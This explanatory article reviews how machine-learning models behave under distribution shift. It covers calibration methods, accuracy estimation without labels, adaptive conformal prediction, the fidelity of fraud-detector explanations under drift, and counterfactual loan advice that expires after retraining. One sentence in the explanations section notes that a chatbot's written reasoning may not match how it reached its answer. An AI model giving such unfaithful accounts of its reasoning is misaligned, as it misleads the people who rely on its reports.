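A T above 1 shrinks the leads and lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The order of the scores stays the same, so the network's answer and accuracy don't change. Developers choose the T that gives the best probabilities on labelled pictures set aside for this purpose. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this single number reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%. They assumed that later pictures would come from the same source as the ones used to choose T.

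A two-class network whose top score leads by 4 on every picture has 98% confidence, but it might be right on only 88% of the clear pictures set aside. Setting the temperature T to 2 halves the lead and lowers confidence to 88%, which matches the accuracy. If fog then reduces accuracy to 60% but the lead before scaling is still 4, confidence stays at 88%, which is 28 points too high. No single temperature suits both conditions, because the right one for foggy pictures, about 10, would also lower confidence to 60% on clear pictures, where accuracy is 88%.

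In real networks, the leads usually shrink somewhat on distorted pictures, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) describes the same mechanism in networks for linked data. The temperature was fitted to the old accuracy and stays fixed while the true accuracy falls. Refitting it to recent outcomes would help, as it does for hospital risk scores, but this requires labels for the changed pictures.

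Lehmann and colleagues fitted each temperature on 400 clear images. At the third cloud strength, temperature scaling raised the satellite encoders' average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 and the general encoders' from 0.241 to 0.251. The changes were small partly because the classifiers were already close to calibrated on clear images, so most of the fitted temperatures were probably near 1.

Some individual models changed more than the averages, in both directions. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of one satellite encoder, Prithvi, by 0.066, but raised Swin-Tiny's by 0.069. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clear images, so the correction would have raised its confidence before it was applied to cloudy ones.

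Temperature scaling helps more when a network starts out overconfident. In the 2019 comparison, it cut the median ECE on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures from 0.127 to 0.049, although the ECE was still above 0.180 in the worst quarter of cases. On a dataset of advertising clicks with some input values randomly replaced, it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

### What ensembles gained and cost

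An *ensemble* averages the probabilities from several networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. The networks tend to agree on familiar pictures and disagree on unfamiliar ones, and disagreement lowers the average. If two networks give "cat" 95% and a third gives it 5%, the average is 65%. But if all three give the same wrong answer high probability, the average stays high.

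Ovadia and colleagues used ensembles of ten networks. They also tested dropout, which runs each picture through one network many times (128 here), randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and averages the answers. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on distorted pictures. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the distorted versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
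|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles did best where the distortion did the most damage. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no such benefit, so the improvement probably came from averaging different networks rather than from size. Ten networks need about ten times the computing and storage of one, although five gave most of the improvement. Dropout needs storage for only one network but has to run it many times for each picture.

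Artificial distortions may not represent how images change in real use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They tested mammogram classifiers on images from other scanners, tissue classifiers on slides from other hospitals, and wildlife classifiers on photographs from other camera locations. A hospital that replaces its scanner faces the same kind of change as in the mammogram tests, although none of the tasks follows one system over time.

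Ensembles of just three models were better calibrated under these shifts than single models, whatever other correction the researchers used. Models that started from a large pretrained network were also better calibrated than models trained from scratch. The poor results of the satellite encoders are consistent with this, because Lehmann and colleagues compared them with other pretrained encoders.

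The best correction Roschewitz and colleagues found for single models was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the pictures used for choosing the temperature. They added about one texture for every ten ordinary pictures and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. This favours a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on all pictures. Calibration improved on shifted pictures but often worsened on familiar ones, the same trade-off as in the fog example. With ensembles, the textures often worsened calibration on shifted pictures too, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the confidence. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model and then averaging worked better for ensembles.

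Another option is to discourage extreme probabilities during training, using two common techniques called label smoothing and entropy regularisation. Together, they halved the ECE under shift on two of the tasks compared with standard training, when the researchers applied no correction afterwards. When they did apply one, the choice of training method made no consistent difference.

In the satellite test, ensembles of five helped much less. Under cloud at the third strength, they reduced the satellite encoders' average ECE from 0.40 to about 0.36, and the general encoders' by less than 0.01. But the five members of each ensemble shared one encoder and differed only in the small linear classifier on top. Linear classifiers fitted to the same encoder outputs tend to be nearly alike, so this was a weaker test of ensembles than one with separately trained networks.

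Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that keeps a range of functions compatible with the training data instead of choosing one. Its confidence falls where those functions disagree. The Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy, but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. It also took more computing and tuning to train.

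At the heaviest cloud strength, the average ECE was about 0.50, so the Gaussian process, by halving it, lowers ECE by 0.25 on cloudy images, but it raises ECE by 0.07 on clear ones. By this rough calculation, it reduces the error overall only if more than about a fifth of the images are that cloudy.

Operators might instead accept imperfect probabilities and have a person check the least confident answers. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by setting aside the least confident 10% of answers. As the distortions grew stronger, the gain in accuracy on the remaining answers shrank towards zero. Confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, so the person would have received an almost arbitrary selection of answers.

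### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Estimating a classifier's current accuracy from the pictures alone would be useful when the correct labels come late or never, but it is impossible without further assumptions.

In the bank's concept drift, P(Y|X) changed while the inputs stayed the same, and no monitoring program can detect such a change from the inputs. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 fields in satellite images "wheat" with 90% confidence. It may be that 900 of the fields contain wheat, or that many farmers have switched to barley that looks the same from above and only 500 do. Any program that uses only the new pictures and the old labelled data gives the same estimate in both cases, so an estimate of 90% accuracy would be right in the first and 40 points too high in the second. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates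 and Labels Shift* that if the inputs have not changed, the natural estimate is that performance has not changed either, and this can be arbitrarily wrong.

Even a visible change in the inputs can have more than one meaning. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can always estimate accuracy correctly if the change might be either covariate shift or label shift. In the bank's original figures, 800 applicants had long credit histories and 200 had short ones. Suppose the mix moves to 700 and 300. Under covariate shift, each group keeps its old default rate, so 9.5% of applicants default overall. Under label shift, defaulters still come half from each group and repayers keep their old proportions, so about 39% of applicants must default to produce the new mix. A model that predicts "will repay" for everybody is right 90.5% of the time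 in the first case and 61% in the second, although the application forms are the same in both.

Estimates become possible once someone is willing to assume what kind of change has happened. If it is pure covariate shift, *importance weighting* works. An analyst takes the old labelled cases and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common:

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

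The weighted accuracy on the old cases then estimates the accuracy on the new ones, but only if the old data include similar cases. If nobody has labelled any cloudy images, there are none to give more weight to, even though the shift is a covariate shift.

Under pure label shift, each class looks as it did before, and an analyst can use the classifier's outputs to work out how common each class has become. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents one such method. Chen and colleagues allow both kinds of change at once, provided that only the outcome and a few inputs shift and the other inputs relate to those as they did before. In their example, customers in some states start cancelling a service more often and customers in others less often, but within each state, the customers who cancel look as they did before. On real datasets, their method reduced the error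 in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. It can still fail if many inputs change together, or if the stable inputs don't distinguish the classes well enough.

Other methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence or from disagreement between several models. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* used such an estimate to adjust the temperature, which halved the remaining gap in a synthetic test but overshot on some other datasets. These methods also depend on the type of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied performance estimation under strong assumptions about the source of the change, but in practice a population can change while its data also become faulty.

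The alternative is to audit the model by labelling a random sample of new cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that a labelled audit is also enough for methods that output sets of possible answers under an unrestricted shift, whereas old labels and new inputs are not. For a simple estimate of overall accuracy, 100 random labels give a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points, and 400 give about five. Retraining often needs far more labels. In one example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), the pictures stay the same but a fixed share of the labels becomes random. An audit only has to estimate one number in this case, whereas a retrained model might learn patterns from the noise.

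### Adjusting a set of answers after each outcome

If labels arrive regularly, a system can use them to correct itself without anyone identifying the type of drift. One method is based on *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. To build sets that contain the right label about 90% of the time, a developer takes labelled pictures that the network did not train on and looks at the probability the network gave to each right label. Suppose this was at least 15% for nine pictures in ten. For a new picture, the set then includes every label with a probability of at least 15%, and it is larger when the prediction is less certain. The sets will contain the right label about 90% of the time as long as new pictures resemble the old ones.

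After drift, that promise no longer holds. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed updating the error level after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the working error level for case t, and γ is the step size. The term err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working level from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055. The next set is then built to miss 5.5% of the time, so it tends to be wider. A hit raises the level from 0.10 to 0.105, and the next set tends to be slightly narrower. Nine hits raise the level by as much as one miss lowers it, so the level is steady when one case in ten is a miss.

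The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T cases, the actual miss rate is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The working level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set includes every label, so the next case must be a hit and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next case must be a miss and the level falls. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows. With these settings, the miss rate over 1,000 cases is within about two percentage points of the target. This holds for any kind of drift, including concept drift.

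But the method guarantees only the average error rate, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction gives. The set for any one picture may be wrong, and the misses may be concentrated in one week or one type of picture. A useless system that listed every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time would also meet the target. With a step size of 0.05, three misses in a row take the working level from 0.10 to below zero, and the system lists every possible label for the next picture. A smaller step avoids such jumps but takes longer to respond to a real change.

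The method also needs prompt feedback after each case. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) warn in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* that large updates based on late outcomes can destabilise a forecasting model, because the conditions behind those outcomes may already have passed. If the labels stop arriving, the working level stays at its last value and the miss rate can drift from the target unnoticed.

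## A fraud detector whose explanations became less faithful

When a fraud detector flags a payment, the analyst who reviews it often sees a short list of the features that contributed most to the alert. The bank eventually learns whether the payment was fraudulent, because the customer confirms or disputes it. But no later event reveals whether the list included the wrong features, so explanations can go out of date even at a bank that checks its alerts carefully.

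### How an attribution goes out of date

The simplest case involves no mistake by the model. In a linear score, which adds up weighted inputs, the usual attribution for each input is

$$\text{contribution}=\text{weight}\times(\text{value}-\text{average})$$

Suppose a bank's loan score gives income a weight of 2, an applicant earns 45 thousand a year, and the average applicant earns 40 thousand. Income then adds 2 × (45 − 40) = 10 points relative to the average. Later the average rises to 50 thousand, because wages have gone up or richer people have started to apply. Income now subtracts 10 points for the same applicant and the same model, although the applicant's score hasn't changed. If income were the only input, the score would be 90 both times, first as 80 + 10 and then as 100 − 10.

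Both attributions are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. If the software still uses the old average, the loan officer's screen lists income as a point in the applicant's favour, although the applicant now earns less than average. The choice of average can also change which input ranks first. If savings add 4 points whichever average is used, income is the main reason for the score when the average is 40 but contributes nothing when the average is 45.

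Updating the average can't correct for concept drift. Suppose forged payslips become common, so that applicants who state higher incomes are now more likely to default, and the correct weight is −2. With the average still at 40, an income of 45 should subtract 10 points, but the unchanged model adds 10. The attribution of +10 is still faithful to the model, but it gets the direction of the real relationship wrong. Other kinds of explanation have related weaknesses. Counterfactual advice can go out of date before the applicant acts on it, and a chatbot's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

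### The experiment with old and new detectors

Most fraud detectors are not linear, so researchers can't check an explanation by reading off the model's weights. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, instead changed the features an explanation had picked out and measured how much the detector's score moved. The score should move a lot if those features drove the decision.

Ozechi used 590,540 transactions, in time order, from a public dataset called IEEE-CIS. Each transaction had 376 usable features. Ozechi trained the detector on the first 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 each.

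The detector was an *isolation forest*, a set of trees that split the data at random places on randomly chosen features. An unusual transaction ends up alone after a few splits. For example, almost any split on the amount separates a $20,000 payment from payments under $200. The forest is trained without being told which transactions were fraudulent. It identifies unusual ones, on the assumption that many frauds are unusual.

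Ozechi trained one forest on the training period and left it unchanged. Four others were each trained on just one of the later windows. For a further comparison, Ozechi retrained the detector on all the data up to each window.

The explanations came from ExIFFI, an attribution method designed for such forests. It follows a transaction down each tree and, at every split, gives credit to the feature used. The credit is the number of training cases before the split divided by the number that remain with the transaction after it. If 10 of 100 cases remain, the feature gets a credit of 10, and if 80 remain, it gets 1.25. ExIFFI adds up each feature's credits over all the trees and scales the totals to sum to one.

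For the fidelity test, Ozechi took the five features with the most credit in the explanation, replaced their values with the medians from the training period, scored the transaction again, and measured the change as a share of the original score. As a control, Ozechi did the same with randomly chosen features. Replacing the single top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, so the explanations contained information about the detector. With 20 features the ratio was 12.2, since 20 random features are likely to include some that matter.

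Ozechi wanted to study covariate shift on its own, so the study also checks for concept drift. Between 54% and 70% of the features had a significantly different distribution in each later window. A separate fraud classifier, trained on the fraud labels, did not get significantly worse over time. The fraud labels also did not help another classifier tell old transactions from new ones, which they should have done if the link between features and fraud had changed. This last check is weak because only 3% to 4% of transactions were fraudulent, so the labels could have added very little to overall accuracy even if fraud patterns had changed a lot.

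The table shows the main results. The last two rows give the results of testing the static forest's explanations of new transactions on the detector retrained on all the data so far.

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions that were fraudulent | 4.32% | 3.49% | 3.13% | 3.75% |
| Static forest: change in score | 3.49% | 3.37% | 3.27% | 3.17% |
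| Forest trained on window 4: change in score | 3.06% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.89% |
| Effect of old explanations, as a share of the effect of fresh ones | 75% | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| Effect of old explanations, as a multiple of random features | 14.2 | 14.9 | 16.3 | 13.7 |

The static forest's fidelity fell by 9.1% from the first window to the last. The absolute change was small, since replacing the top five features moved the score by 3.5% at the start and 3.2% at the end. When Ozechi used the static forest's explanations for the retrained detector, they had 72% to 77% of the effect of the detector's own explanations. That gap did not widen over the four windows, and the old explanations remained about 14 times as informative as random features. The same mismatch would occur if a company updated its detector but left the explanation software attached to the previous version.

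### Did the explanations age?

Ozechi concludes that fidelity declines under drift and needs its own monitoring. The figures are compatible with this, but they also fit a less worrying account. All five forests, including those trained on later windows, had their highest fidelity in the first window. The forest trained on the fourth window had its lowest fidelity on that window, its own training data. Its explanations can't have been out of date for that window, so something about the later transactions must have lowered the measure for every forest.

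Iovine and colleagues correct for the same problem in accuracy benchmarks by dividing by the result of a newly trained model, and this also works here. The static forest's fidelity was 1.14 times that of the fourth-window forest in the first window and 1.10 times in the last. By this rough calculation, the static forest lost about 4% relative to the fourth-window forest, less than half its uncorrected decline of 9.1%. The static forest also had the highest fidelity of all five forests in every window, so retraining on a single recent window did not make explanations more faithful by this measure.

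The old medians may also have affected the result. The linear score's attribution is always exact, so its fidelity should be perfect. But if the tester replaces an income of 45 with the old median of 40, the score falls from 90 to 80, a change of 11%. If incomes have drifted down to 42, the same replacement lowers the score from 84 to 80, a change of less than 5%. Fidelity appears to have fallen by more than half, although the explanation is still exact. If incomes had drifted up to 50 instead, fidelity would seem to have improved to 20%.

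There is some evidence against a general movement of this kind. In the retrained detectors, replacing random features changed the score by about 0.2% in all four windows, so the typical feature had not moved much closer to its old median. The top five features could still have behaved differently, and a second test with medians from the current window would help settle the question. Even with current medians, replacing only a few values can create a transaction that could never occur.

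Ozechi treats the gap between old and fresh explanations as a fixed drawback of using an older explanation. The gap's timing suggests that drift did not cause most of it. The detector retrained for the first window shared 86% of its training data with the static forest, yet the gap was already 25%. By the fourth window, the retrained detector shared only 60%, but the gap had grown only to 28%. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so even two grown on identical data would give somewhat different explanations. Comparing the static forest with a second one grown on the same data would show how much of the gap appears without drift, but Ozechi reports no such comparison.

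The study also doesn't show explanations getting worse while detection holds steady. The static forest's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alerts that were right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The area under its precision-recall curve, a related measure taken over all alert thresholds, fell by 46%. Both declines were much larger than the 9% loss of fidelity, so anyone monitoring either measure would have noticed a problem. Ozechi acknowledges that detection and fidelity declined together, but still warns, plausibly, that a detector may keep making reasonable predictions while its explanations get worse.

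An F1 score of 0.27 is also low. A detector would get that score if it caught 27% of frauds and 27% of its alerts were correct. Most of its alerts would be false, so an analyst who read the top five features as signs of fraud would usually be mistaken, however faithful the explanation. The results may not carry over to a stronger detector. As Ozechi points out, they come from one dataset, one type of detector and one attribution method.

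The replacement test needs only the model and the new transactions, so a bank can run it the same day. The usual measures of detection have to wait until frauds are confirmed. But because the replacement test doesn't use confirmed frauds, it can't detect concept drift.

### Stable explanations and faithful ones

An easier way to monitor explanations is to check whether they stay the same. The fraud detector's explanations looked reliable by that standard. The correlation between feature rankings in neighbouring windows was 0.81 to 0.83, and the top five features' share of the total credit fell only from 18% to 17%. But a list of those five features conveyed little, because more than four-fifths of the credit went to other features.

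Rankings can stay the same while the top features lose influence. If three features contribute 10, 4 and 1 points before an update and 5, 4 and 1 after it, their order is unchanged, but the top feature's share of the total falls from two-thirds to half. A correlation over all 376 features can also hide changes among the five that the analyst sees, because most of the 376 have little weight.

In the extreme case, a program could print "amount, time of day, country" for every transaction, whatever the detector did. Its explanations would be perfectly stable but faithful only by luck. If an update reversed the effect of the amount, an explanation would have to change to remain faithful.

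A faithful explanation can also be unstable. In the loan example, the contribution of income moved from +10 to −10 although the model had not changed, and both figures were right. Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral produced the same effect in a simulation in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*. They trained two models on artificial data series, left them unchanged, and followed their attributions over nine later periods in which the series shifted, drifted and grew noisier in a repeating pattern. The AUC never fell below 0.93, but for cases from the unstable stretches, the attributions of one input rose and fell with the changes in the data.

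They propose an index of how predictable such a series of attributions is. At each step, a formula predicts the next attribution from the previous ones, allowing for a trend. The surprise r is the difference between the actual value and the prediction, divided by the typical spread of the series. Each surprise then costs

$$\ell(r)=\frac{r^2}{\tau^2+r^2}$$

and the index is 1 minus the average cost. With the sensitivity τ set to 1, a surprise as large as the typical spread costs 0.5, and one three times as large costs 0.9. The index is useful for finding the moment when something changed. Ostrowski and colleagues do not claim that it identifies the cause, and a low value may simply mean that the attributions are following the data as they should.

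The Explanation Reliability Index has a similar limit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between an explanation and the one that follows a small change, such as added noise, a minor model update or a mild shift in the data. Identical explanations score 1, and explanations at a distance of 1 score 0.5. "Reliability" here means stability, so the program that prints the same three words every time would score 1. In the paper's tests, some of the highest scorers were general measures of statistical association, which were included for reference and do not explain individual decisions. Sengupta and colleagues intend the index to complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them.

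Large instability is nevertheless worth investigating, even in a model that still performs well. *Explainability and Interpretability in Concept and Data Drift* (Pelosi, Cacciagrano and Piangerelli, 2025), a review of 82 papers, describes work by Ouatiti and colleagues on predictions from software logs. About 40% of the features taken from log messages reversed the direction of their effect over time while the AUC stayed stable. An engineer relying on the old explanations would have misunderstood the effects of many of those features, and the AUC would not have revealed the error.

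### Regenerating explanations and refreshing the comparison

Ozechi advises treating an explanation as tied to the model that produced it, and generating new explanations after every update. This is sensible even if drift was not the main cause of the gap, because the gap existed from the first retraining. The advice also means a bank should record which version of the detector produced each explanation, so that an analyst who reopens an old case does not read the explanation as a description of the current system.

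Regenerating explanations can take a lot of computation. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, estimates each feature's effect by averaging over many combinations of the other features. In *On Handling Concept Drift, Calibration and Explainability in Non-Stationary Environments*, Kebir and Tabia therefore trained a small decision tree to approximate SHAP for use on devices with little computing power. On four datasets of network traffic and smart-home activity, the tree explained 1,000 predictions in about 0.002 seconds, while SHAP took between 0.09 and 8 seconds. On average, 94% to 99% of the tree's five most important features were also in SHAP's top five.

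But the imitation had learned from old examples, and its error rose at the points where the data drifted. Its explanations therefore matched the model less closely, whereas the attribution in the forged-payslip example matched the model exactly. If an operator retrains the model but not the imitation, the quick explanations will still describe the old model. One safeguard would be to run full SHAP on a small random sample of new cases and compare the results with the imitation's.

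The comparison group may also need updating, depending on the question. An applicant who wants to know how they compare with other people applying now needs the current average. An auditor checking whether the model treats the same person differently from last year should use the same average for both years, or changes in the population will look like changes in the model.

When both the population and the model have changed, their effects are hard to separate. Suppose the average income rises from 40 to 50 and retraining raises the weight from 2 to 3. The contribution of an income of 45 goes from +10 to −15. If the auditor updates the average first, the population accounts for −20 of the change and the model for −5. If the auditor updates the weight first, the model accounts for +5 and the population for −30. The total is −25 either way, but even whether the new model appears to have helped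 the applicant depends on the order. An honest report would give both sets of figures.

### Attributions that follow a stream of data

Some models learn from each new case as it arrives, so there is no single update after which to regenerate the explanations. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) adapts an attribution method to this setting. The adapted method estimates how much each feature currently reduces the model's error, compared with always giving the model's average prediction, but it does not explain individual decisions.

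For each new case, the method reveals the features to the model one at a time in random order and credits each feature with the resulting fall in error. While a feature is still hidden, the method fills in values from a small store of earlier cases. It then blends the new credit Δ into the running estimate φ:

$$\phi_t=(1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1}+\alpha\,\Delta_t$$

With α = 0.01, each new case counts for 1% of the estimate, and older cases gradually count for less. A larger α makes the estimate follow changes faster but also makes it noisier.

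The store of earlier cases acts as a comparison group, and each new case replaces a random member of it. In a store of 100, any given case therefore has about an even chance of remaining after the next 69 arrivals. This solves the problem of the outdated average without anyone having to decide when to update it.

Muschalik and colleagues tested the method on artificial streams in which the correct importance of each feature was known and changed abruptly. When changes were frequent, the method's mean squared error was about 0.035. Recalculating the importance over a sliding window of recent cases, with the same amount of computing, gave errors of 0.25 to 0.46 because the window still included cases from before the change. Once those cases had dropped out, the sliding window sometimes reached the correct new values sooner than the method did.

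In a well-known Australian electricity dataset, one price feature has no values for roughly the first 20,000 records. The running attributions showed that the model began to rely on this feature once its values appeared, which a plot of performance alone would not have shown. In a simulated water network, the researchers attributed a model's error to individual pressure sensors, and the faulty sensor stood out.

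The method worked without human labels in the water example because the model's task was to reproduce the sensor readings. For fraud, the method can't calculate the error until each transaction has been labeled as fraudulent or not, so its estimates would arrive as late as the fraud reports.

The hidden features can also be filled in in more than one defensible way. In another test, applicants with salaries above 75,000 never received commission, and the others received at least 10,000. Filling in commission independently of salary created impossible applicants and made commission appear important. When the commission values were chosen to match salary, commission received almost no credit, because salary already provided the same information. The first method showed what the model had learned to use, while the second showed which inputs added information. Switching between them would change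 an organisation's attributions even without drift.

### Explanations of the drift itself

Changes in attributions can also help engineers work out what has drifted. Pelosi and colleagues describe a dashboard by Duckworth's group for a model of hospital admissions from an emergency department. In March 2020, three inputs became more important at once: breathing rate, arrival by ambulance and the triage discriminator (the sign or symptom that sets how urgently a patient is seen). Doctors could recognise a wave of respiratory illness from this pattern well before the AUC fell much. But if a model has not been retrained, its attributions change only because its inputs do, so staff still need to follow outcomes to notice concept drift.

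Siirtola and Röning (2023), in *Feature Relevance Analysis to Explain Concept Drift*, used changes in feature relevance to identify the reason for drift in a model that recognises human activities and keeps learning from new data. They listed typical causes and found that each had a distinctive effect on which features mattered. A monitoring program can then compare a new pattern of changes with the known ones. It would presumably miss a cause that isn't on the list, or mistake it for the most similar one that is.

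A more general approach works without the original model. In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) train a new classifier to tell whether each case comes from before or after the change, and then explain that classifier. Suppose it is trained on 1,000 transactions from spring and 1,000 from autumn. If it gives every transaction a 50% chance of coming from either season, it has found no drift. If it gives payments from a certain type of phone a 90% chance of coming from autumn, an attribution will pick out phone type. In Ozechi's study, a classifier of this kind told old transactions from new ones with about 70% accuracy, so an attribution of its output could have shown which features had shifted.

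This method describes every difference between the two periods, whether or not it matters for the decisions, so a new file format might dominate the explanation. The simplest version also requires someone to know when the change happened, although there is another version for continuous change.

Finding the affected cases is harder still. In their survey of drift research, Hinder and colleagues compared three methods on artificial data in which the affected cases were known. One did barely better than chance, and another rarely reached an AUC of 0.6. The third, based on random forests, could be nearly perfect with enough data, but only if the drift affected individual features. It did much worse when the drift showed only in combinations of features, which is also the kind of drift people are least likely to spot.

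Explicit rules are easier to read than attribution scores. In *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, Basci, Greco and colleagues trained an image classifier to sort portraits by sex after removing all the men with earrings from the training set. Its accuracy was 98% on ordinary portraits and 89% on portraits of men with earrings. They then fitted if-then rules to the classifier's answers. Two of the rules classify a person with earrings and no lipstick as not male, with or without a beard. An engineer reading these rules would immediately see what had gone wrong and which pictures to add to the training set.

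The rules agreed with the classifier on about 90% of pictures, but they relied on human labels for earrings, lipstick and beards. The researchers also tried two automatic ways of detecting these attributes from the classifier's internal numbers. On the portraits of men with earrings, both had an accuracy of 0.00 at detecting earrings. The researchers attributed such failures to the small size of men's earrings. The training pictures probably also contributed, since none showed a man wearing earrings. An automatic version of the method would therefore have missed the one attribute that had drifted.

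### How few of these methods have met their users

There is very little evidence on whether any of this helps a bank's analysts make better decisions. Of the 82 papers that Pelosi and colleagues reviewed, 76 had explanations meant for data scientists or other experts, and only 15 had explanations meant for end users (some had both). The reviewers found just five explicit measures of explanation quality, each in a single paper, and only some of these involved asking people. Muschalik and colleagues call for tests of how people use explanations that keep changing, and Hinder and colleagues call for user studies in general. Basci and colleagues report no test of whether readers understood the rules.

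In one encouraging exception in the review, Mannmeusel and colleagues had people label new examples for a text classifier and showed them, as they worked, which words had influenced it. The labellers became more efficient and stayed so after the explanations were removed. But they were teaching the model and had a reason to look for its mistakes. A fraud analyst with a queue of alerts has less time for that, and the list of features on the screen looks the same whether it comes from the current detector or last year's.

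## Advice to rejected applicants that expires

A bank rejects an applicant who earns 45 thousand a year and explains that it would have approved the loan at an income of 50 thousand. A year later, after extra shifts and a promotion, the applicant earns 50 thousand. But the bank has since retrained its model, which now requires 52 thousand, so it rejects the applicant again. The advice was correct for the old model, but the applicant spent a year following it before learning that it no longer applied.

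*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) introduced counterfactual advice, also called "algorithmic recourse", for automated decisions. The usual method searches for the smallest change to a person's inputs that reverses the decision. In *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, Ferrario and Loi (2020) call it an "unfortunate counterfactual event" when someone follows the advice and a retrained model rejects them anyway. They argue that repeated events of this kind damage trust in the lender as well as in the model.

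### Why 50 became 52

Advice can expire because the population changes. Suppose the bank lends to the top 40% of applicants each year. If wages rise generally, the income needed to qualify may rise from 50 to 52, even though the bank scores everyone as before. The change can also affect the applicant's own income. If employers in the applicant's industry cut hours, someone who followed all the advice may still earn only 48.

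Advice can also expire because the model is retrained. If prices rise, borrowers who earn 50 may start to default as often as those who earned 48 used to, and a retrained model will require a higher income. This is concept drift, and the higher requirement is correct. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) gives two examples of reasons to retrain, a recession and a mass change in borrowers' behaviour in response to earlier advice. But the requirement can also change when nothing in the world has changed. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which refitting a model, even on the same data, invalidated earlier advice.

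The advice can fail even if the model is never retrained, because applicants compete for a limited number of loans. If the bank has money for 100 loans and 150 rejected applicants raise their incomes to 50, at least 50 of them will be rejected again.

Some advice fails even when there is no drift, because it leaves out a condition. A bank may tell someone to earn more and owe less without mentioning that the model also rewards a long time in the same job. An applicant who changes employer to get a higher salary could lose as much of their score for the job change as they gain for the salary.

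### How much advice survived retraining

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were the first to measure how often model updates invalidate advice. They trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for the people it rejected, then trained a second model of the same type, with the same settings, on a changed dataset. They counted advice as invalidated if the second model would still reject a person who had followed it exactly.

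They used three pairs of datasets. The first held US-style bail decisions, with about 8,400 records from 1978 and 8,600 from 1980.

The school datasets recorded whether 129 students in Jordan and 122 in Kuwait passed or failed, so they differed by place rather than time. The credit datasets contained 900 applicants from a well-known German collection and 900 from a corrected edition of it.

The researchers compared two main ways of generating advice. The "nearest change" method looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision, and the "actionable" method uses only values that already occur in the data. For the credit data, they had a causal model of how the inputs affect one another, so they also tested a method that takes those effects into account. The table gives the percentage of advice invalidated. A dash means the method found no advice or the researchers did not test that combination.

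| Model | Bail, nearest | Bail, actionable | Schools, nearest | Schools, actionable | Credit, nearest | Credit, actionable | Credit, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98 | 97 | 66 | 77 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Random forest | under 1 | under 1 | 76 | – | 37 | 35 | 96 |
| Boosted trees | under 1 | 0 | 57 | – | 24 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100 | 3 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 100 | – |
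| Small neural network | 91 | 19 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Larger neural network | under 1 | 0 | 30 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

No method of giving advice produced advice that stayed valid in every case, and a model type that did well on one dataset could do badly on another. With random forests, almost all the advice stayed valid on the bail data, but over a third of it became invalid on the credit data, and 96% did when the advice came from the causal method. Advice could also become invalid without a drop in the model's accuracy. On the bail data, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 94% to 95% while nearly all of its advice stopped working.

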